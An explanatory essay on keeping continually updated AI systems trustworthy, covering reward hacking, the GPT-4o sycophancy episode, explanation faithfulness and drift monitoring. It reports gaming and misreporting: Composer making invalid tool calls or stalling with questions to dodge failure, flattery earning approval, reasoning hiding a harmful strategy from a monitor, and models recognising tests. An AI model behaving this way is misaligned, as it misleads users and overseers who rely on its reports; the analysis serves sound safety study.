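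The training also produced two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its makers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer fails a certain kind of task 70% of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

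The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit them. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argue that it also makes hacking harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, and their complaints act as bug reports. The argument has some merit, since no one in a simulation needs the code to work. But the clarifying questions are a poor example. A user who gets a sensible-looking question has little reason to complain, and Cursor found the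 problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The company also does not compare how long the same exploit would have lasted in a simulation, so its two cases can't show that users expose exploits sooner. Users also have to put up with the behaviour until it is fixed. The argument is weakest when users like the exploit, because then their responses reinforce it.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

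OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

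OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI released the changes together, its account does not establish how much the buttons contributed.

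Before release, offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also looked good, since the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because thumbs-up ratings were among the results OpenAI looked at in A/B tests, and the update had trained the model to earn them. For example, if users approve of 80% of flattering replies and 70% of candid ones, a model that goes from 20% to 60% flattering replies raises its approval from 72% to 76%, and the added flattery would look like an improvement in the test.

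Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company says that the testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the new version too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway because users of that version returned more often. The warning is more specific in this account, but in both accounts OpenAI put the A/B results ahead of its testers' judgement.

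OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since two days of public use revealed a problem that the offline tests had missed. But the people in the A/B test were real users too, and their responses had favoured the new version.

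OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try new versions early.

GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test (lower is better), compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 was a new model, so these figures do not show how much the new approval process helped.

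OpenAI also continued to train on users' behaviour. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model should answer each request. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct, the only one of these three that does not depend on what users like.

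## How explanations fail, and why updates make it worse

People can approve of an explanation just because it sounds right. A hospital that cannot retest its alert model every month may hope to rely on the model's explanations between tests. This would work only if the explanations matched what the model does and staff recognised any faults the explanations revealed. Experiments have found problems with both, and an update can make a correct explanation false.

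### Kinds of explanation and tests of fidelity

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the inputs. *Efficient Self-Adaptation using Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Corsa, 2024) applies two common methods to simulated robots, drones and vehicles that adjust their own behaviour. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input among the cases and measures how much worse the model does. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. For an image, the attribution is usually a heatmap.

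A *surrogate model* is a simple model that approximates a complex one, for all cases or only for those close to a particular case. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "the bank would have lent to you if your debt had been £5,000 lower". Language models can produce *written reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Internal readings* translate the numbers inside a network into concepts or sentences.

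| Kind | Faithful if | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The inputs with the most credit have the most effect | Change those inputs, or plant a cue and see whether the method finds it |
| Surrogate model | It gives the same outputs for the same reasons | Count how often the two models agree |
| Counterfactual | The stated change would alter the output | Make the change and run the model again |
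| Written reasoning | The stated steps led to the answer, and no important one is missing | Plant a hint, or delete or corrupt a step |
| Internal reading | The concepts it names are present and affect the output | Alter the internal values, or try to recover them from the description |

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard that fits all five kinds: a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the function did not use them as a maximum and minimum. If the names caused the error, neutral names should prevent it. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

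### Two models that agree on every test case

Suppose the hospital measures each patient's pulse with a bedside monitor and a wristband. Let x₁ be 1 if the monitor shows a fast pulse and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for the wristband. In the validation data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and half of the patients have a fast pulse. Two alert models each calculate a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Model A has weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), and model B has (0, 1).

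| | Both show a fast pulse | Neither does | Monitor fast, wristband reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The models give the same score to every patient in the validation data, so no accuracy figure from those data can distinguish them. When the wristbands' batteries run out and x₂ drops to 0, model A still raises the alert, but model B does not.

Training gives no reason to prefer either model, because any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly, which makes this a simple case of underspecification. The two inputs are equal, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

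A faithful explanation would credit the monitor for A's alerts and the wristband for B's. Permutation importance does this. Shuffling the monitor readings makes model A wrong for half of the patients, while shuffling the wristband readings does not affect it. SHAP's result depends on how it fills in an input it leaves out. Model A's score for a patient with a fast pulse is 0.5 above average. If SHAP draws the missing value from all patients, it credits all 0.5 to the monitor. If it draws only from patients who match on the other input, it credits 0.25 to each device, and it does the same for model B. The second method correctly describes how much information each device carries in the data, but it does not show which device each model uses, which matters when the batteries fail.

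A surrogate can also agree with a model on every validation patient and still give a completely wrong account of how it works. The rule "raise an alert if the wristband shows a fast pulse" agrees with model A on all of these patients, although model A ignores the wristband. If the hospital's screen simply gives "fast pulse" as the reason for an alert, the nurses get the same explanation from both models.

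### Can people find a faulty model by its explanations?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty models using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put a tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

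The researchers then compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag. They used a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for two of the four heatmap methods:

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, model relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, model ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
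| Guided backpropagation, model relies on tag | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation, model ignores tag | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model was using it.

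An engineer who doesn't know about the tag will probably look at images without one. On such images, the maps from faulty and normal models had similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.75, and the researchers conclude that the maps did not reveal the fault. Most scores were low, so the maps did differ, but not in a way that gives a reason to suspect a tag that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

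The group also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A random half were warned beforehand which misleading cues to look for. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4, whether or not people had been warned. Among people who had not been warned, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median only to 3, the midpoint of the scale. The median fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names.

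*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some of these methods may detect unknown cues. However, it evaluates the methods themselves, and people can still overlook what a method shows even when that method does well in such an evaluation.

The second experiment made the fault much easier to see. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.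 The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well as predictions.

| | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model and fell to about 62% with the biased models. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore shows no reliable benefit from heatmaps, but the interval is wide enough that they could prevent more than half of the harm.

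These heatmaps showed accurately that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that marked signs of low bone density outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious. So the clinicians failed to use explanations that were faithful, unlike the partly unfaithful heatmaps in the earlier study. The survey was online, and its participants were younger than average for the profession. Radiologists might have done better.

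Explanations of a good model may not add much either. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two kinds of attribution for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Such ratings show only that people like an explanation.

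### Written reasoning

Written reasoning looks more useful than a heatmap because anyone can follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets four conditions for such reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, no important cause may be missing, and the steps must follow proper standards of argument. The paper illustrates the second condition with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt includes the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", a model may copy 32 as its answer without mentioning the hint.

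In the reviewed experiments, models' explanations often left out part of what had produced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It reached the right answer by combining an estimate from something like a lookup table with a separate calculation, but when asked for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying digits.

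*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful reasoning across models and datasets. It also found that a model's answer tended to be less faithful to its reasoning when the model was less certain of that answer, with correlations ranging from 0.33 to 0.80.

The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39% of the time in one study and 59% in another. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured overall faithfulness for the same kind of behaviour at 69.7% with a language-model judge and 82.6% with a mostly rule-based one, although both ranked the models in the same order. Even a high rate would not show that the explanations are complete, since a model can mention the hint and still leave out other causes. Deleting reasoning steps to see whether the answer changes can also mislead, because the shortened text may be unlike anything the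 model would write, and that alone may change the answer.

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, and that otherwise a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which plants errors in the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. This is a problem for hospitals because a tidy explanation may have the least to do with the answer when the case is easy.

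Many researchers rely on it anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning is faithful. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

### Reading the network's internal activity

If the text leaves things out, researchers can look inside the model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that many methods for doing this start from a concept a person has chosen. TCAV is one of these methods, which is why it helped most when participants already knew what to look for.

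A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), needs no such list. It trains two language models together, one to describe a set of internal values in words and the other to recover the values from the description alone. Good recovery shows that the description preserved the information, but it doesn't prove that the words mean the same thing to a reader as to the second model, because training rewards only recovery. The descriptions did become more informative during training.

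Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated its situation as a test but did not write that it was one. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the signal exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the written reasoning showed no sign of it. The signal also appeared in about 4% of ordinary conversations used as a control, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence. The signal also changed as predicted when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which is stronger evidence.

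Karvonen and colleagues put this method and two others to a harder test. They gave a language model a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Similar tools had done well on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, probably because a quirk shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. Natural faults seldom stand out like that. The predictor could read internal values but not change them, so the result does not cover methods that change those values.

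Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms and has moved towards safety work that can pay off within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translations in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from full reverse-engineering by December 2025.

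### What an update does to an explanation

An explanation describes one version of a model. Suppose model B is in service in May, and the hospital's manual correctly states that alerts depend on the wristband. In June, retraining from a new random start produces model A. The manual is now wrong, but every check on the old validation data still supports it, because its rule gives the right output for every patient in that data. Staff who follow the manual will distrust alerts when the batteries fail, even though model A, unlike model B, still works then.

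The same problem can affect a system that uses explanations to adjust its own settings. Corsa's design ranks the inputs by importance when the system goes into service, then concentrates its search for better settings on the highest-ranked ones, which saves computation. But if engineers later retrain the predictive model without recalculating the ranking, the system may search among settings that no longer matter much.

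Attributions can also change while accuracy stays the same. If the weights go from (1, 0) in one month to (0.3, 0.7) in the next, the model still fits every validation patient, but its score when the wristband fails drops from 1 to 0.3. A change in attributions can therefore reveal a problem that accuracy does not. It can also be noise, because some explanation methods give different results on each run. The maker can check by running the method several times on the same version of the model and seeing how much the results vary. Explanation tools change too. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, Anthropic, 2026) describes a new version of a tool for reading concepts inside a model, which finds intermediate steps in reasoning more reliably than the old one. An auditor who used the old tool in spring and the new one in autumn would need to run one of them on both versions of the model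 before concluding that a difference came from the model.

Explanations can become more or less reliable even when the model is fixed. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* concerns a system that rates surgeons' skill. The researchers trained it at one hospital and scored how reliable its explanations were for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. The scores were 0.54 and 0.47 at that hospital, 0.63 and 0.63 at a second, and 0.58 and 0.63 at a third. Explanations were therefore more reliable for the first group at the original hospital, but less reliable for that group at the third.

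Researchers have compared models' written reasoning across versions. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-V3 mentioned hints 7% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training in reasoning, mentioned them 59% of the time. Recent changes have gone the other way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that based its oversight on the older models' reasoning would have to check whether that oversight still works for the new ones.

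The update rule can make explanations less faithful if it rewards them for how they look. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, training penalised a model when a monitor found a problem in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing its harmful strategy. Approval ratings from users could have a similar effect, since users can't see what determined the answer. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model's reasoning, once improved, may become unfaithful again in later training.

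Counterfactual advice can also fail because the model may change while people are acting on it. Suppose that a bank approves a loan if income minus debt is at least £30,000. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £15,000 falls £5,000 short, and the bank advises her to repay that much. By the time she has done so, the bank has retrained its model, which now requires income minus *half* of the debt to be at least £36,000. Her figure is £35,000, so the bank refuses her again, even though its advice was faithful to the model it was using at the time.

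The advice may have contributed to the change. If many applicants pay off debts because the bank told them to, low debt becomes a weaker sign of careful borrowing, and retraining may give it less weight. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would be lending by a rule that its current model no longer uses. It could instead recommend a larger repayment to leave a margin, but this costs the applicant more and still fails if the rule changes enough.

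### Can tested performance replace explanation?

Because many explanations perform poorly, some writers would rather rely on tests. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always done so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective. On this view, patients need evidence that a model is reliable for a specific use, and demanding an explanation can cause deaths if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model.

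The argument is strong for a locked model in a stable setting, but the alert model, unlike aspirin, changes from month to month. London's position can accommodate this because he asks for evidence about the actual use. It then requires a new test after each relevant change, which is hard to provide for an adaptive system.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion from the weakness of the explanations. They argue that present methods can help developers examine a model as a whole but cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap may mark the correct part of a lung without showing what the model found there. They recommend thorough validation instead, including tests at other hospitals. The later Jabbour experiment supports their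 doubts about clinicians as a safeguard. It doesn't show that validation works when the model and the patients are both changing, and unreliable explanations can't replace validation tests that have gone out of date.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or sums of a few weighted factors. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that for data in tables, readable models are often just as accurate as complex ones.

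The pulse example supports Rudin. If the hospital can read the weights, it can see that model B depends on the wristband and choose model A without giving up any accuracy. It can also compare June's weights with May's in a minute. Reading the weights is harder with 200 overlapping inputs, and barely possible for images and language. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have made language models easier to read by removing most of the connections, but that such a model has to be far larger to match an ordinary one. Even in a perfectly readable model, the weights would not reveal a change in the outside world, such as the revised guideline.

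The choice is also less stark than the dispute suggests, because an explanation can lead to a better test, as with the bear classifier that relied on snow. A test with the wristbands off would give a measured answer even if the explanation that prompted it was wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar case, in which Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an internal pattern linked to that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The original result was misleading, and running the same test on more cases would not have corrected it. However, people don't use the altered model, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves in use either.

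## Detecting failure during operation

Explanations and tests before release cannot cover later changes, so operators also need to monitor a system while it runs. They can track its inputs, outputs or errors.

| Monitor | When data arrive | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A new mix of patients, a faulty sensor | Whether the change does harm; a change in the correct answers |
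| Outputs and confidence | At once | A surge or collapse in alerts, falling confidence | Errors that the model makes confidently |
| Labelled errors | After days or months | A real rise in errors | The cause; errors that nobody records |

### Alarms on inputs

A change in a model's inputs may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, gave distorted images to a network that reads handwritten digits. Blur and zigzag lines visibly changed the images, but only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 percentage points they allowed. That was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. Conversely, a revised diagnostic guideline can make a model less accurate without setting off any alarm that monitors its inputs.

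*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for individual inputs that are unlike the training data. A typical detector measures the distance between a network's internal values for a new input and those for the nearest training examples, and flags the input if the distance is above a threshold.

Such detectors can support an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument holds only inside the system's operational domain, so it needs evidence that the system can detect when it has left that domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls for engineers to set measurable targets for this detection, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. It also warns against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". For a car built for Europe,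 a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be missing from the training data. A detector might flag both, but the European sign is a reason to add training data rather than to stop the car from driving.

Recent error rates would make most such targets hard to meet. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a detector that separated familiar from unfamiliar scans with an AUROC of 0.85 on one medical dataset, better than two established methods. But when its threshold was set to classify 95% of one kind of scan correctly, it misclassified 68% of the other kind. The detector therefore either missed about two thirds of the unfamiliar scans or flagged about two thirds of the familiar ones, depending on which kind was held at 95%. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods on 14 medical datasets and found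 that results from natural images did not carry over, so a hospital can't simply choose the detector that does best on everyday photographs.

Results outside medicine can be worse. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. Across 264 combinations of task, network and shift, the best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For some tasks, a classifier trained on labelled examples could use the network's internal values to distinguish shifted from unshifted inputs, so a better detector might work. For others, even this classifier failed, which suggests that the network had discarded the information needed to distinguish them.

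The average is low partly because some shifts were harmless. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network was no less accurate on the unfamiliar materials. In the rest, detectors based on distance or density did better the more accuracy dropped. Even so, they were a weak safeguard. Declining to predict the cases a detector flagged as most unusual achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over declining cases at random.

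### Why confidence can rise as accuracy falls

A model's confidence comes from the same calculation as its answer, so a bad input can distort both. Suppose a model sets the log-odds of dangerous illness at (pulse − 110) / 10. For a patient with a pulse of 80, it gives a 5% chance of dangerous illness and is therefore 95% confident that the case is routine. If a faulty monitor counts every beat twice and reports 160, the model becomes 99% confident that the patient is dangerously ill, so an alarm set to go off when confidence falls would miss the fault.

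Adaptation by entropy minimisation can make this worse because it rewards confidence. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) note that a model's uncertainty tends to fall over time under TENT, a common method of this kind. They tested a simple monitor that uses average uncertainty as an estimate of the error rate. As they added increasing noise to photographs, the monitor missed the harmful rise in error in all but one comparison.

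Counting a model's outputs can catch some failures that its confidence scores do not reveal. When the ward model in the earlier example collapsed, it stopped issuing alerts, which a daily count would have shown.

### Counting errors as they arrive

If the correct answers are available, the hospital can count errors directly. It then has to decide when a run of errors is more than chance would explain, and repeated testing makes this harder. Suppose it tests each month's patients separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

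Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a *sequential* test, which allows the hospital to look as often as it likes:

1. Decide which errors to count and how large a rise to tolerate.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the original error rate from the validation data, and add the tolerance. The sum is the limit.
3. As correct answers arrive, update a lower confidence bound on the error rate in use. This bound must have a high probability, such as 95%, of staying below the true rate at *every* look.
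4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound passes the limit.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed in steps 2 and 3. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if the distribution keeps changing during the test.

One way to get a bound that stays valid at every look is to treat the test as a bet. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, also build their monitor this way. Suppose that the hospital sets a fixed limit of 5%, which leaves some room above the validated 3.8%. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the true rate is higher. After each patient,

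new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(z − 0.05)],

where z is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1, an error multiplies the stake by 1.95 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.95. At an error rate of exactly 5% the gambler breaks even on average, since 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, and at a lower rate the gambler loses. The chance that the stake ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the hospital can raise the alarm at £20. The lower bound in step 3 is the lowest limit against which such a bet has not yet won.

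In the regional unit, where the error rate is 11%, the model might be wrong about 12 of the first 108 patients. The stake would then be £22 and the alarm would have gone off. If the model were wrong about four of 108 patients, which is close to the validated rate, the stake would be down to 7p.

The older Hoeffding bound needs more patients. To establish with 95% confidence that a measured rate of 11% is above 3.8%, a rise of 7.2 points, it takes

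n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.072²) ≈ 289

labelled cases. This is valid for only one look, at a sample size fixed in advance, and it treats the 3.8% as exact. Against the 5% limit, the number rises to about 416. Hoeffding's formula allows for the most variable outcomes possible, while the bet takes advantage of the fact that errors are rare. Smaller rises take much longer to establish by either method. Under Hoeffding's formula, half the rise needs four times as many patients.

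The choice of error in step 1 matters as much as the formula. If 5% of patients are dangerously ill, a collapsed model that rates everyone as routine misses all of them, but its error rate is 5% and never exceeds the limit. The hospital should run a separate test on the share of ill patients that the model misses.

A long record of low error can also delay the alarm. When conditions keep changing, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the regional unit opens after 10,000 patients with an error rate of 3.8%, it takes another 2,000 patients at 11% before the average even reaches 5%. A gambler who has lost almost everything over those 10,000 patients has a similar problem, because the losses must be won back before the alarm can sound. The hospital can start a new test each month and leave the old ones running, but this weakens the guarantee from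 a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm to an average wait of at least 20 months before one.

### Late and missing labels

These counts assume that the hospital learns each outcome immediately. With 1,000 admissions a month, 108 patients arrive in about three days and 289 in about nine. If it takes 30 days to confirm an outcome, the alarms sound around day 33 and day 39, so the better formula gives a warning only six days sooner. By day 33 the model has assessed about 1,100 patients and made about 120 errors, 80 more than it would have made at the validated error rate.

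Staff may also have time to confirm only some outcomes. If they review one patient in ten, collecting 289 labelled cases takes nearly three months. With monthly retraining, those cases come from three versions of the model, and few may come from the newest.

Complex patients stay in hospital longer, so their outcomes arrive later, and this delay can hide the problem altogether. If 90% of the outcomes received so far belong to routine patients, the same share as in the original test, the measured error rate is still 3.8%, although the true rate is 11%. The hospital can avoid this by waiting for nearly all the outcomes from one week's admissions before counting any of them, but that delays the alarm further.

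Some labels never arrive. Suppose that half of the errors are missed patients, and that the hospital investigates only patients with an alert and counts everyone else as correctly assessed. The measured error rate is then 5.5%, so the rise appears to be 1.7 points instead of 7.2, and establishing it with Hoeffding's formula takes about 5,200 patients. The bet against the 5% limit would probably never win, because a stake with λ = 1 tends to shrink at an error rate of 5.5%. More records of the same kind would not correct the bias. Treatment also distorts these records when it prevents the predicted illness. A full review of randomly chosen patients, with and without alerts, would find the missed cases but take staff time.

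### Monitoring with few labels or none

A second model can help estimate the alert's error rate when few labels are available. Suppose a language model reads 1,000 unconfirmed records and its answers imply that the alert is wrong for 8% of patients. Staff confirm the outcomes of 100 other patients. The alert is wrong for 11 of these, but the language model's answers imply only 7 errors. The language model has understated the error rate by 4 percentage points in this group, so adding 4 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

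In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with a sequential test. In one experiment they added increasing noise to images, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. A monitor that used only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 800, and the combined monitor at about step 760. In a test on a small language model, the error passed the limit at step 280 and the alarms came at about steps 530 and 500, a similarly modest gain. Both tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter guarantee would have meant longer delays.

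Schirmer and colleagues try to estimate the error rate without new labels. Suppose that, on old labelled cases, the model was uncertain about 10 in every 100 patients and right about 7 of those 10. If it is later uncertain about 20 in every 100, the method estimates that its error rate is at least 20 − 7 = 13%. This is valid if any increase in the share of uncertain but correct answers is no larger than the current share of confident but wrong ones. Because adaptation changes how confident the model is overall, the method resets the threshold for "uncertain" after each update by running the new version on the old labelled cases.

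The monitor raised an alarm on severely noisy photographs in fewer than 25 steps for each adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the limit. It also detected a model that had collapsed to a single answer. But it failed for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, until the researchers replaced the uncertainty measure with a distance measure.

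Zhang and colleagues included this monitor in their image experiment, and it never raised an alarm. Their noise was milder, and their model was fixed, which Schirmer and colleagues had found to be a harder case. Checking the method's assumption requires new labels. If a guideline were revised, the assumption could still hold, but the estimated minimum would not change.

### Responding to an alarm

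Rotalinti and colleagues caution that several kinds of drift can produce the same fall in performance, so a rise in errors is not enough to identify the cause. The hospital can separate a change in the model from a change in the patients by running the original version silently beside the current one. In the earlier June update example, going back to the original would remove only 1.6 points of the 8.8-point rise.

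*Freezing* stops further updates and keeps the current version in service. It is quick to do and easy to reverse, and it can halt a collapse that has just begun, but it doesn't correct the errors the model already makes. After a false alarm, the hospital misses updates that would have helped. If the next update would have cut the error rate from 11% to 6%, freezing for a month means 50 more errors per 1,000 patients during that month.

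*Restoring* an earlier version undoes a bad update if the hospital has kept a copy that works with its current equipment and data formats. For an agent, the hospital must also restore the old notes. A false alarm does more harm here than with freezing, because the hospital loses every improvement made since the saved version.

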